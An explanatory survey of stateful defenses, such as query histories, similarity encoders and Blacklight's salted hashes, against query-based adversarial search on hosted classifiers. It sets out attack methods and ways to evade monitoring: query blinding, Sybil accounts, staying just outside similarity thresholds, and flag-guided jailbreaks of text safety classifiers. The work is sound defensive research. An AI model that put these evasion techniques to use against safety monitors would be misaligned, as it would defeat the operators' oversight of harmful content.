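# Stateful query monitoring and rate limiting as defenses against query-based adversarial search

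## How an attacker searches a classifier by querying it, and why the history of queries might help

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into "dog" or "truck", or emails into "spam" or "not spam". Many companies keep their classifiers on their own servers, where customers send inputs over the internet and get a category back. Google Cloud Vision, for example, labels images this way. Researchers have known since about 2013 that someone can make a neural network classifier put an input in the wrong category by changing the input so slightly that a person would hardly notice. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

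An attacker can find an adversarial input without a copy of the classifier. They send an input, read the result, change the input a little and send it again, using each result to choose the next change. This query-based search can take anywhere from a handful of queries to several million. Most defenses against it are stateless, meaning they judge each query alone. A stateful defense also records past queries in a query store and checks it for signs of a search. The operator can add rate limits, which cap how many queries a customer may send in a given period, and can close the accounts of customers it suspects.

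### What the attacker sees and may change

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed the first stateful defense against adversarial examples, and later work has kept most of its setup. A company hosts an image classifier, and anyone with an account can send it any image. An attacker can open as many accounts as they like, though each may require something like a valid phone number or credit card. The attacker has only black-box access, meaning they can't see the classifier's weights, the numbers that fix its behavior. The defender sees every query.

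How much the attacker learns from a query depends on what the service returns. Internally, the classifier computes a probability for each category. With score feedback, the attacker receives some or all of these probabilities, while hard-label feedback gives only the winning category. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) cites Google Cloud Vision, which returned scores for only a few top categories, and Google Photos, which showed labels without scores. Chen and colleagues regard hard-label feedback as the most realistic case.

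The attacker also works within a limit on how far the input may change. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) defines an adversarial example, for an image x with correct label y and a classifier f, as any x′ such that f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation budget. Many experiments measure the distance by the largest change to any single pixel value and set ε at 0.05, one twentieth of the range from dark to bright. Without a budget, anyone could get the label "truck" by sending a picture of a truck. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is much harder.

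### Two families of search, tried on two pixels

Chen and colleagues sort hard-label attacks into those that estimate a gradient and those that follow the decision boundary, and most attacks that use scores rely on the same two ideas. A toy classifier can show both. Suppose an image has only two pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 100, and the service blocks any image for which three times the first pixel's brightness plus the second's exceeds 205. The attacker, who does not know this rule, starts with the image (60, 40), which the service blocks because its total is 220. The attacker's budget allows a change of at most 10 in each pixel's brightness.

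If the service returns the total as a score, the attacker can estimate the gradient, which is how fast the score changes with each pixel. They send (61, 40) and (59, 40) and get 223 and 217, then send (60, 41) and (60, 39) and get 221 and 219. Brightening either pixel raises the score, so the attacker darkens both by the full 10 and sends (50, 30). This fifth query scores 180 and passes.

If the service returns only "blocked" or "allowed", the attacker can search along the decision boundary, the line where the verdict changes. They start from any allowed image, however far outside the budget, say (60, 0). The point halfway back to the original, (60, 20), passes. The service blocks (60, 30), so the boundary lies between them. The attacker then tries a step to each side of (60, 20). The service blocks (66, 20) and allows (54, 20), so they move to (54, 20). The point halfway from there to the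 original, (57, 30), totals 201 and passes. It differs from the original by 3 and 10, which is inside the budget, and it took six queries to find.

Real images make both methods more laborious. A photograph at the size many classifiers take has about 150,000 values, and nudging each one up and down would cost 300,000 queries for a single gradient estimate. Ilyas and colleagues instead add random noise to all the pixels at once. They query the image with a noise pattern added and with the same pattern subtracted, and weight the pattern by the difference in score. With n noise patterns uᵢ, scaled by a small number σ, the estimate is

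g = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ uᵢ · [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)]

where P is the score of the category the attacker wants. The attacker takes a small step along g, trims the result back to the budget and repeats. When the service hides its scores, they jitter the image at random many times and use the share of copies that get the wanted label as a substitute. That multiplies the bill, because the default settings spend 50 queries on each substitute score.

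Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, turned the boundary walk into a practical method, the Boundary Attack. It starts from an image that already has the wrong label, such as random noise, and alternates a random sideways step with a small step toward the original, keeping only moves that leave the label wrong. It adjusts the step sizes so that about half of the sideways steps succeed. On ResNet-50, a widely used image network, its typical final distortion was smaller than that of one leading attack with full access to the weights, and slightly larger than that of another. Hiding both the weights and the scores therefore did not alone protect a classifier from an attacker willing to make many queries.

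### Random search, and how few queries a search now needs

Attacks in both families multiplied, and the benchmark *BlackboxBench* (2023) covers 29 query-based methods. The more important change was that attacks came to need fewer queries. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) dispensed with gradient estimation. It covers the image with faint vertical stripes, then repeatedly recolors a randomly placed square as strongly as the limit on distortion allows, keeping each change that moves the score in the right direction. This random search works because image networks react strongly to small patches of uniform color. On VGG-16, a common network, the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images, so the median attack took one query.

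Square Attack needs scores, but *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses similarly few queries and needs only labels. It works out a promising starting direction from the image's mix of coarse and fine detail, without using any queries, and then flips blocks of that pattern to see which version crosses the boundary soonest. The table compares its result with earlier ones. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny ones, and every row uses a budget of 0.05.

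| Search | Feedback | Goal | Classifier | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimation, Ilyas and colleagues | scores | targeted | Inception v3, ImageNet | median 11,550 |
| Gradient estimation, Ilyas and colleagues | labels only | targeted | Inception v3, ImageNet | median 2.7 million |
| Gradient estimation, Chen and colleagues | labels only | targeted | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | mean 325,200 |
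| Boundary walk, Chen and colleagues | labels only | targeted | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | mean 14,720 |
| Random search, Andriushchenko and colleagues | scores | untargeted | ResNet-50, ImageNet | median 11 |
| Block flipping, Liu and colleagues | labels only | untargeted | ResNet-50, ImageNet | median 39 |

The fall from millions of queries to dozens reflects both better methods and an easier goal, and Liu and colleagues concede that their starting pattern may not steer well toward a chosen category. The two untargeted rows are closer to a fair comparison, and in them hiding the scores multiplies the attacker's median query count by only three or four. A version of the attack also worked against four commercial image-labeling services, from Google, Baidu, Tencent and Imagga, succeeding on 75% to 100% of images with an average of about 20 queries. For a filter with only two verdicts, targeted and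 untargeted search are the same, because the only wrong label is the one the attacker wants.

### Why judging each input alone has proved hard

The obvious countermeasure is a second program that inspects each input and rejects the adversarial ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten such detectors and found that they could be evaded, some of them even by an attacker who did not know the detector was there. The features these detectors relied on were not inherent to adversarial examples.

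Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a more general reason for pessimism. Suppose a detector accepts unaltered inputs, and either rejects or correctly labels any input altered by up to a distance ε. Then anyone can use it to build a classifier that correctly labels every input altered by up to ε/2, with no option to reject. If the detector accepts an input, the classifier returns the detector's label. Otherwise, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 for one the detector accepts, and returns that input's label. The search always succeeds because the unaltered original is within range, and the label is correct because any input it finds is within ε of the original.

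Tramèr uses the construction to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. It does not prove that detection is impossible, and it is far too slow to use in practice because it searches every nearby input. Of 14 published detectors, 12 claimed results that would imply classifiers far more robust than any known. He argues that extra computing time has not so far led to robust classifiers, so those claims deserved as much suspicion as a sudden breakthrough in classification.

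A defender who keeps a history of queries can look for signs of a search instead of judging each input alone. In the toy example, (61, 40) and (59, 40) are each unremarkable images, but one customer sending both within a short time, along with (60, 41) and (60, 39), is evidence of a search. Chen and colleagues built their defense on the hypothesis that the sequence of queries in a search differs from the sequence in ordinary use, whatever the individual queries look like. Tramèr's result does not bear on this hypothesis because it concerns single inputs. The detector has to act before the search ends, because an attacker who has found a working adversarial example needs only one query to use it.

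### The same problem in text

Attackers run a similar search against services that moderate text. A guard model is a classifier that labels prompts or responses as allowed or disallowed, and a moderation endpoint is a hosted service that runs such a classifier on content sent to it. The attacker looks for a wording that keeps the forbidden meaning and still passes. The perturbation budget has no exact equivalent for text, because text changes in whole words and a small change of wording can shift a model's behavior unpredictably. Much as with images, the attacker receives either scores or only the model's output.

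Defenses for text have done no better against determined attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defenses meant to stop people from talking language models into forbidden behavior or hijacking them through text the models read. Most were originally reported to stop almost all attacks, but attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) got past leading companies' safety classifiers using only whether each query was flagged. Their search raised many flags, and they recommend batch-level monitoring, which looks for patterns across many interactions.

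### Five premises

The case for stateful defense, in images or in text, rests on five premises.

1. **The search needs many queries to the target.** *Blacklight* (2020), which presents a well-known detector for images, took it as given that even the most efficient attacks need thousands of queries. For untargeted search Square Attack had already undercut that figure months earlier. The premise holds up better when the classifier is itself hard to fool: against an ImageNet network trained on adversarial examples, Liu and colleagues succeeded on only about half of the images within 1,000 queries.

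2. **Those queries resemble one another or share some other trace.** Small steps and repeated sampling around one image produce near-duplicates, as the toy search did. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, add a trace in the order of the answers: each query in a search depends on earlier results, so the scores are correlated over time. An attacker can try to break the resemblance by query blinding, which means transforming each query before sending it so that it looks unrelated to the others while its answer stays useful.

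3. **Ordinary traffic does not look like this.** Lee and colleagues give the awkward case of a surveillance camera, which sends one nearly identical frame after another for innocent reasons.

4. **The defender can tell which queries belong together.** An attacker may bury the search among harmless queries, or spread it over Sybil accounts, that is, many accounts under one person's control.

5. **Detection costs the attacker more than it costs the defender and ordinary users.** The defender pays for storage and comparison, and some customers will have honest queries refused. The attacker may lose no more than an account that took a minute to open.

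If one of the first four fails, the detector misses the search or raises so many false alarms that the search is lost among them. The detector still works if only the fifth fails, but the attacker can continue the search anyway.

### What no query history can catch

Query monitoring cannot detect the search in a pure transfer attack, because the attacker doesn't query the target during it. The attacker instead trains or borrows a similar model, finds an adversarial example on that model, and submits it to the target. This often works because different models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes, though targeted examples transfer less reliably. The classifier itself therefore has to resist these attacks. When Chen and colleagues tested a simple untargeted transfer attack on CIFAR-10, it succeeded 73.8% of the time against an ordinary network and 14.4% of the time against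 one trained on adversarial examples from several other models. The second network misclassified 14.6% of unaltered images, compared with 7.8% for the ordinary one.

Query history also doesn't help against an attacker who will accept any misclassified image. If the classifier is right 92% of the time, as theirs was, trying about 13 unrelated images should turn up an error. An attacker who can download the classifier, as anyone can with some guard models, may run the whole search on their own computer, where the operator can't record the queries.

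## How detectors measure similarity between queries

Stateful defense assumes that the queries in an adversarial search resemble one another, so the defender needs a rule for when two inputs count as similar. The rule should ignore the small changes an attacker makes from one query to the next but separate the different pictures that ordinary customers send. It must also be fast, because a busy service may need to compare each new query with millions of old ones.

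### The common pipeline

Feng and colleagues break a stateful defense into a few parts that sit in front of the classifier. A feature extractor, h, turns each incoming query x into a compact description, h(x). The query store, Q, holds the descriptions of past queries, either for one account or for the whole service. A similarity procedure measures how far h(x) lies from the closest stored descriptions. If that distance falls below a threshold τ, the new query is a collision, meaning that it is too similar to a stored one, and the service refuses to answer or closes the account. Otherwise the classifier answers as usual. In its simplest form, the condition for a collision is

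min d(h(x), h(z)) < τ, taken over all stored queries z in Q

where d is a measure of distance. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), the defenses differ mainly in their choice of h.

The two-pixel classifier from the introduction shows how the threshold affects detection. Let h leave the image unchanged, let d be the straight-line distance, and let τ be 5. The attacker has already sent (60, 40). The first probe of the gradient search, (61, 40), is only 1 away, so it collides. In the boundary search, the first five queries, (60, 0), (60, 20), (60, 30), (66, 20) and (54, 20), are each at least 6 from every earlier one. The sixth, (57, 30), collides because it is 3 from (60, 30), so the detector stops the search at the query that would have succeeded. With a threshold of 2, it would have missed the boundary search.

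The early detectors all compare a new query with stored queries one by one. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes two weaknesses of this approach. Unrelated benign queries sometimes look alike, and an attacker can adjust the size and direction of each step to stay just outside the threshold. Later designs address these weaknesses by analyzing the whole sequence of queries.

### A learned measure of likeness

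The simplest measure of similarity between two images is the distance between their raw pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels in three colors, so it can be treated as a point with 3,072 coordinates. Chen and colleagues rejected this measure because an attacker can inflate the distance without changing what the picture shows. Adding 0.05 to every value brightens the picture slightly and moves it by 0.05 × √3072, or about 2.77, while the queries in an ordinary gradient-estimation attack lie only about 0.03 from the image they surround. Small rotations and shifts also produce large pixel distances. The service would also have to keep a full copy of every image customers send, which takes up storage and puts their privacy at risk.

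They instead trained a neural network, the similarity encoder, to turn each image into 256 numbers, so that pictures that look alike to a person end up close together. They began with a small network that classified CIFAR-10 images with 76% accuracy, replaced its last layer with one that outputs 256 numbers, and continued the training on pairs of images. In a positive pair, the second image is a copy of the first after a random change that preserves its content, such as a rotation, a crop or a change of contrast. In a negative pair, the two images are different pictures. The training reduces a quantity called the contrastive loss:

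L = ‖eᵢ − eₚ‖² + max(0, m² − ‖eⱼ − eₙ‖²)

Here eᵢ and eₚ are the encodings of the positive pair, and eⱼ and eₙ those of the negative pair. The first term pulls a picture and its altered copy together. The second pushes different pictures apart until they are a margin m from each other. Chen and colleagues set m to √10, so a negative pair at distance 2 adds 10 − 4 = 6 to the loss, while one at distance 4 adds nothing.

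The detector encodes each new query and finds the 50 nearest encodings in the same account's history. It averages the 50 distances and reports an attack if the average falls below the threshold. The operator then clears the history and closes the account, either immediately or after a random number of further queries to hide which query triggered the detection. The detector needs 50 stored queries for comparison, so it cannot detect an attack before the account's 51st query.

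Chen and colleagues chose the threshold by treating the CIFAR-10 training set as a stream of queries in random order and finding the value at which the detector would flag 0.1% of them. That 0.1% is the false positive rate, the share of ordinary queries wrongly treated as part of an attack. They acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate. They used the same procedure to choose the number of neighbors. An ordinary image may have one close match by chance but seldom has many, so averaging over more neighbors permits a looser threshold at the same false positive rate, and a looser threshold is harder to evade. The benefit leveled off at around 50 neighbors, and each further neighbor delays the first possible detection and adds computation.

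The encoder outperformed pixel distance only when attackers disguised their queries heavily. Chen and colleagues tested both measures against gradient-estimation attacks that transformed each query before sending it. When the transformations moved an image by 2.32 on average, the two measures caught the attacks equally often, because the disguised queries still fell within the pixel-distance threshold of 5.07. When the transformations moved an image by 5.10, the encoder did better. It made 481 detections per successful attack against brightness changes, compared with 60 for pixel distance, and 97 against disguises that a second neural network had learned to produce, compared with 12.

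Clearing the history after each detection limits how many queries the detector can flag. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022) derived this limit for the same detector in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*. After each detection, the history must collect k queries again before another detection is possible, so Q queries produce at most Q/(k + 1) detections. With k = 3, ten queries produce at most two detections. With k = 50, the detector can flag at most one query in 51, or just under 2%.

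In Chen and colleagues' 2019 experiments, the detector worked at this limit against unmodified attacks. The boundary walk needed 14,720 queries on average, which allows 288 detections, and the detector made 288. The gradient-estimation attack needed 325,200, which allows 6,376, and the detector made 6,377. Both attacks still succeeded every time, because the experiment let the attacker continue after each detection as if with a new account. The defense therefore depended on what those accounts would cost.

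### Blacklight's fingerprints

*Blacklight* is designed to keep one query store for the whole service, so that attackers gain nothing by switching accounts. Searching such a large store must be fast. In the paper's tests, comparing one ImageNet image pixel by pixel with a million earlier ones took 23 minutes. The 2019 detector, with all queries placed in a single account, took 12 seconds per query with a million CIFAR-10 images stored, while the classifier took 50 milliseconds. Both methods take longer as the number of stored queries grows.

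Hashing lets a detector check for a match without comparing each query with every stored one. A hash function turns any input into a short string, and a computer can quickly look up whether it has seen that string before. Ordinary hashes can't find similar images, because changing a single pixel produces an unrelated string. Perceptual hashes, which services use to find copies of known pictures, still match an image after considerable alteration, but they also match different pictures that look alike. When the designers tried a common perceptual hash, it wrongly flagged 67% of the frames in a collection of videos. They needed a hash that would match only near-duplicates, and they built one in five steps.

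1. **Quantize the pixels.** Blacklight adds a secret random number, called a salt, to each pixel value, wraps the result around at 255, and sorts it into buckets 50 wide. Suppose the salt for some position is 90. A value of 137 becomes 227 and falls into the bucket from 200 to 249. If the attacker nudges the value to 139, it becomes 229 and stays in the same bucket. With a salt of 62, the same nudge would carry it from 199 to 201 and into the next bucket.

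2. **Cut the image into windows.** It lays the rows of pixels end to end and slides a window along the resulting line, one value at a time. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and with a window of 20 this gives 3,072 − 20 + 1 = 3,053 overlapping windows.

3. **Hash every window.** It applies a standard one-way hash function, SHA-3, with a second secret salt. One-way means that nobody can work back from the hash to the input. The image now has 3,053 hashes.

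4. **Keep 50 of them.** It sorts the hashes in numerical order and keeps the top 50 as the image's fingerprint.

5. **Look for a match.** If more than 25 of the 50 hashes also appear in any one stored fingerprint, the query is a collision.

Changing one value enough to move it into another bucket alters at most 20 of the 3,053 hashes, and on average about a third of one hash in the fingerprint. The sorting in the fourth step matters as much as the hashing, because it selects mostly the same windows whenever two images are nearly the same. If Blacklight kept 50 windows at random each time, two fingerprints of the same image would share fewer than one hash on average. Sorting also prevents an attacker who lacks the salt from working out which 50 windows Blacklight keeps, because the hashes are unpredictable.

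Blacklight keeps an index from each hash to the queries that contained it. To check a new query, it looks up the query's 50 hashes and finds the earlier query that shares the most of them. With a million CIFAR-10 queries stored, the check took 4 to 8 milliseconds on a desktop computer, and the time did not grow with the number of stored queries. The fingerprints took up about 2 gigabytes. Blacklight quantizes images only for this comparison, so the classifier receives the original image.

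The salt in the first step protects against attackers who understand the scheme. An attacker who knows the bucket boundaries can push one value per window just over a boundary and change every hash with little distortion. The designers tested this attack with the salt switched off, letting the attacker first probe for the bucket size. It succeeded in up to a quarter of attempts on CIFAR-10 and in none with the salt on. Later attackers found other ways past the detector by studying which queries it rejected.

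The designers chose the remaining settings using a mathematical analysis, described below, and tests supported their choices. Coverage, the share of an attack's queries that the detector catches, rose quickly as the bucket width increased from 1 to 50, then leveled off for most attacks. Widths near 100 began to produce noticeable false positives. Longer windows reduced both coverage and false positives. The designers lengthened the window from 20 to 50 for ImageNet, whose images are larger, and for MNIST, whose handwritten digits share so much black background that many windows from two different digits would match.

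### What the bound on matches establishes

Keeping 50 hashes out of thousands means that chance affects the comparison, and the 2020 draft of *Blacklight* analyzes how much. Let N be the number of hashes per image, D the number by which two images' full sets differ, S the size of the fingerprint and T the matching threshold. The probability that Blacklight flags the pair is at most

Q⁺(D) = Σ C(N − D, k) · C(D, S − k) / C(N, S), summed over k from T + 1 to the smaller of S and N − D

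where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The formula gives the chance that more than T of S randomly drawn hashes come from the N − D that the two images share. To prove that it is an upper limit, the designers imagine a fingerprint that always picks the same shared hashes for both images. Such a fingerprint can only exaggerate the overlap. A second formula, which imagines the two selections as fully independent, gives a lower limit.

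For CIFAR-10, with N = 3,053, S = 50 and T = 25, the upper bound is about 44% when half the hashes differ and below 1 in 10,000 when three quarters differ. Measurements on real queries followed the curve closely. An operator can therefore check how many hashes two ordinary images typically share and set T to get an acceptable false positive rate. Because the bound takes D as given, it shows that Blacklight will rarely flag images that differ in most of their hashes, but it does not show whether an attacker's queries must be more alike than that.

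### The invariant argument

The 2020 draft of *Blacklight* answers this with a four-premise argument based on what it calls an invariant of black-box attacks, a property that every such attack must have.

1. A successful attack ends with an image inside the perturbation budget, close to the original.
2. An attacker who cannot see the weights reaches that image by refining queries step by step, using the answers to earlier ones.
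3. A refinement that converges contains at least two queries closer together than some small distance μ.
4. Ordinary queries almost never lie that close together.

If all four conditions hold, a detector that flags every pair of queries closer than μ will detect any attack and rarely flag other users. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to keep each query at least μ away from all previous ones. According to the draft, this would contradict the limit on distortion.

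The first premise is true by definition for an attacker with a query budget. The second has become weaker because Square Attack can succeed on its first query, which leaves no pair of queries to compare.

The Blacklight paper supports the third premise with attacks on an ImageNet classifier, in which consecutive queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary images. This result covers only attacks that existed at the time, and Blacklight's own settings show that the budget does not force future attacks to keep their queries so similar. A budget of 0.05 lets each value move by about 13 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. With buckets 50 wide, a value that moves 13 steps has roughly a one in four chance of changing bucket. A window keeps its hash only if all 20 of its values stay in their buckets. If every value moves 13 steps, the probability of that is about 0.75^20,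 or 0.003. Two images within the budget can therefore share almost none of their hashes.

Detectors can recognize a search by its much smaller steps. The random noise in a typical gradient estimate changes each value by at most 0.001, about a quarter of one level on the 0–255 pixel scale, and leaves more than 90% of the windows intact. Larger steps help the attacker. On CIFAR-10, Blacklight detected all boundary walks and all attacks by HopSkipJump, a faster descendant of the boundary walk, at a perturbation budget of 0.05. At a budget of 0.15, it detected 75% of the boundary walks and 55% of the HopSkipJump attacks. Lowering the threshold from 25 matching hashes to 15 recovered most of the lost detections but raised the false positive rate to 0.74%.

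The evidence for the fourth premise came from 2,000 random pairs of images, which are easy to tell apart, unlike successive frames from a security camera. The version of *Blacklight* published at a security conference in 2022 softened the claim, calling the defense "not future-proof" because an attack that did not produce similar queries would evade it.

### How Blacklight performed

The 2020 draft tested five attacks, and the version published in 2022 tested eight. The eight include the score-based and label-only forms of gradient estimation from Ilyas and colleagues, the Boundary Attack, and HopSkipJump, which combines boundary walking with gradient estimates. QEBA and the policy-driven attack refine HopSkipJump, ECO replaces the gradient estimate with a search over discrete changes, and SurFree uses the geometry of the boundary. The designers ran each attack against classifiers for handwritten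 digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They started every run from a random test image, aimed for a random wrong label, and stopped at the first success or after 100,000 queries. They ran each combination of attack and classifier 1,000 times, or 500 times for ImageNet.

Blacklight detected every attack in all 32 combinations. Detection usually took 2 to 8 queries, but 18 to 42 for the Boundary Attack, which starts far from the original image and takes longer to approach it. Coverage was above 96% for every attack except the Boundary Attack, where it was about 64% on three of the tasks and 95% on ImageNet. No attack succeeded when the service refused to answer flagged queries, even when the Boundary Attack was extended to a million queries. The false positive rate on the test images was below 0.1%, though naturally similar pictures raise it.

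The absence of successful attacks is most informative on CIFAR-10, where the same attacks succeeded 89% to 100% of the time without the detector. On the handwritten digits, the label-only gradient attack succeeded in only 1% of runs against the unprotected classifier, so Blacklight had little to prevent. The attackers in these runs did not know about the detector and did not try to evade it.

HopSkipJump needed about 1,200 queries on average to succeed on unprotected CIFAR-10. Blacklight let 2.9% of the attack's queries through, which over 100,000 queries is 2,900 answers, more than twice the number needed, so a shortage of answers does not fully explain why the attacks failed. The likely reason is that Blacklight refuses the near-duplicates that the attack uses to estimate its next direction. The queries that get through are scattered, and their answers reveal little about the boundary near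 the original image.

The designers considered responses to a collision other than refusing the query. Banning the account would harm an honest customer with every false alarm and do little to stop someone with many accounts. Misleading answers might confuse attackers or help identify them, but they take more computation to produce. Refusing a single query barely affects an honest customer, so the service can tolerate some false alarms. Refusal works only if the detector catches a high share of the attack queries, since the service still answers those it misses.

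Newer attacks need far fewer queries than those of 2020, so the most relevant of the remaining tests are those of short searches. Blacklight's designers took recorded attacks on CIFAR-10 and kept only an even sample of the queries. With 50 queries left, Blacklight detected all the attacks of four types and 89% of the boundary walks. With 10 left, it detected between 91% and 100% for three types, 48% of the boundary walks and 31% of the label-only gradient attacks. The designers also simulated an attacker who somehow learns the exact gradient from each answer. One such attack finished in about six queries and was detected in every run, while another finished in about three and escaped in 19% of runs. These results are encouraging for the defender, but a new attack may make larger changes with its few queries than a thinned-out old one does. The eight attacks did not include Square Attack.

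### Why the 2019 detector covered so few queries

*Blacklight* tested the 2019 detector on the same CIFAR-10 attacks, with attackers who moved to a new account after each ban. The table gives each detector's coverage, the average number of queries before the first detection, and the attack success rate (the share of attempted searches that end in a working adversarial image).

| Attack | Coverage, 2019 detector | Coverage, Blacklight | Queries to first detection, 2019 / Blacklight | Attack success, 2019 / Blacklight |
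|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimation, scores | 1.8% | 98.3% | 52 / 2 | 97% / 0% |
| Gradient estimation, labels only | 1.3% | 98.7% | 52 / 2 | 85% / 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 1.0% | 64.4% | 54 / 25 | 86% / 0% |
| ECO | 1.8% | 99.4% | 53 / 2 | 88% / 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 1.7% | 97.1% | 52 / 7 | 100% / 0% |
| QEBA | 1.6% | 96.9% | 52 / 6 | 100% / 0% |
| SurFree | 1.9% | 96.8% | 52 / 8 | 100% / 0% |
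| Policy-driven | 2.1% | 97.3% | 53 / 7 | 98% / 0% |

In one recorded attack, the 2019 detector caught 6 of 328 queries, and the attacker received answers to the other 322. All the success rates under this detector were the same as those with no defense.

All but one of these coverage figures are at or below the ceiling of one query in 51 that results from clearing the history, and the exception, 2.1%, is only slightly above it. Zheng and colleagues suggest multiplying coverage by k + 1, so that 100% represents the most detections the design permits. On that scale, the 2019 detector scores from about 50% to about 100%, and Blacklight scores from 64% to 99%. Both score lowest on the Boundary Attack. The two detectors therefore seem about equally good at recognizing that an attacker's queries are alike.

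Most of the gap comes from whether accounts share a query history and what the service does after a collision. The 2020 draft of *Blacklight* attributes the clearing to the computation required, which is part of the reason, since a detector that compares every query with all the others must keep its store small. Zheng and colleagues give a more direct reason: the attacker returns with a new account, and the operator cannot know that both accounts belong to the same person. A detector with a separate history for each account then has no earlier queries to compare against, however fast it runs. Fast lookup made a shared history practical, and with it the service could refuse nearly every repeated probe.

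### PIHA and other ways of comparing queries

*PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) returned to perceptual hashing with a hash designed to detect query-based attacks. As Feng and colleagues describe it, PIHA smooths away fine detail with a low-pass filter and converts the image to a format that separates brightness from color. It then divides the image into blocks and computes local binary patterns, which record whether each pixel is brighter or darker than its neighbors. Lightening the whole image evenly should leave these patterns largely unchanged because they depend on relative brightness, but in Blacklight it can move many pixel values into new buckets. PIHA compares the hash with its nearest match in a store of hashes shared across the whole service, and refuses the query if the two are too close.

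Feng and colleagues also examined IIoT-SDA, which protects a malware classifier for industrial equipment. IIoT-SDA arranges a program's code as a grid of numbers so that an encoder can process it much like an image. The table shows how the four designs combine the parts of the pipeline.

| Detector | Description of a query | History | Comparison | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 detector | encoding from a neural network | per account | mean distance to 50 nearest | ban the account |
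| Blacklight | 50 hashes of pixel windows | whole service | best match | refuse the query |
| PIHA | perceptual hash of blocks | whole service | best match | refuse the query |
| IIoT-SDA | encoding from a neural network | per account | distance to 11 nearest | refuse the query |

Defenders use the same pipeline against other attacks. PRADA, which predates the 2019 detector, is designed to detect attempts to copy a model by collecting its answers. It raises an alarm when the distances between one account's queries stop following the bell curve typical of ordinary use. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker can restore the curve by adding dummy queries. The detector that Zheng and colleagues studied targets adversarial reprogramming, in which an attacker makes a classifier perform a different task. For example, surrounding medical images with a certain pattern can make an animal classifier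 sort them by diagnosis. Designing that pattern takes many similar queries, so the 2019 method can detect it with little change.

Detectors can also use signals other than similarity. Lee and colleagues describe boundary detection, which looks for a run of queries whose two most probable categories have nearly equal probabilities, because an adversarial search spends much of its time near the boundary between categories. A camera sending similar frames would not trigger this detector as long as the classifier was confident about what they showed. However, the method may detect an attack late, since an attacker whose queries have reached the boundary is probably already close to a working adversarial example.

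## When ordinary traffic looks like an attack

The third premise of stateful defense is that honest customers seldom send queries as alike as those in a search. But suppose another customer of the two-pixel classifier sends two harmless images, (20, 30) and (23, 30), which are 3 apart. A threshold of 5 stops the boundary search but also flags this customer, while a threshold of 2 flags neither. No threshold can flag the search without flagging the customer, because the closest pair in the search, (57, 30) and (60, 30), is also 3 apart.

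### What the theory limits

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* puts this trade-off into mathematical form. It starts with a simplified detector that rounds every pixel value to the nearest whole number and flags a query if all its rounded values match those of an earlier one. Each ordinary image is a point on the grid of whole numbers plus a little random noise, and no two images share a grid point. That is about the best case a defender could hope for. The false positive rate, α_fp, is the chance that an ordinary image strays out of its own grid cell. The attacker adds noise with standard deviation β to each of the image's d values, as in gradient estimation. The detection rate, α_det, then obeys

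α_det ≤ 1 − (2 − 2Φ(1/(2β)))^d · (1 − α_fp)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. With a single value (d = 1) and β = 0.5, the ceiling on detection is 68.3% if the detector makes no false alarms and 71.4% if it flags 10% of ordinary images. Tolerating false alarms raises the ceiling, and noisier queries lower it.

This formula is almost uninformative for a real image. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and any number noticeably below 1 raised to that power is practically zero, which leaves a ceiling of 100%. The formula uses the chance that the noise pushes every value out of its cell, but a query escapes this detector as soon as one value leaves. Substituting the correct chance, 1 − (2Φ(1/(2β)) − 1)^d, into the same proof gives a much tighter ceiling. It is still 99.8% at β = 0.1, but about 7% at β = 0.15. A detector that requires every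 value to match therefore fails abruptly as β increases, which is a good reason for Blacklight to require only half of its hashes to match.

The paper's second theorem covers detectors that compare distances with a threshold τ. It assumes that the distance between two descriptions is always at least K_L times and at most K_U times the distance between the images themselves. Let M be the average distance between two ordinary images. A detected query can carry noise no longer than τ/K_L. Two ordinary images collide whenever they lie within τ/K_U of each other, and because they lie M apart on average, a threshold much larger than K_U · M would make most of them collide. Combining these facts gives

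α_det ≤ the probability that the noise is no longer than (K_U/K_L) · M / (1 − α_fp)

The effect is in the expected direction, but the limit is hardly restrictive. Raising the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1% produces ten times as many false alarms but increases the permitted noise length by less than 1%. Because the ratio K_U/K_L is never below 1, the ceiling drops noticeably only when the noise is about as long as the distance between two unrelated pictures. Successive queries were much closer together than that in the attacks that Blacklight's designers measured.

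The theorem's false alarm rate is also for a single pair of images, while a service compares each query with every query it has stored. If collisions between ordinary images were independent, they would have to occur in no more than one pair in 10 billion for a service with 10 million stored queries to keep its false alarm rate per query at 0.1%.

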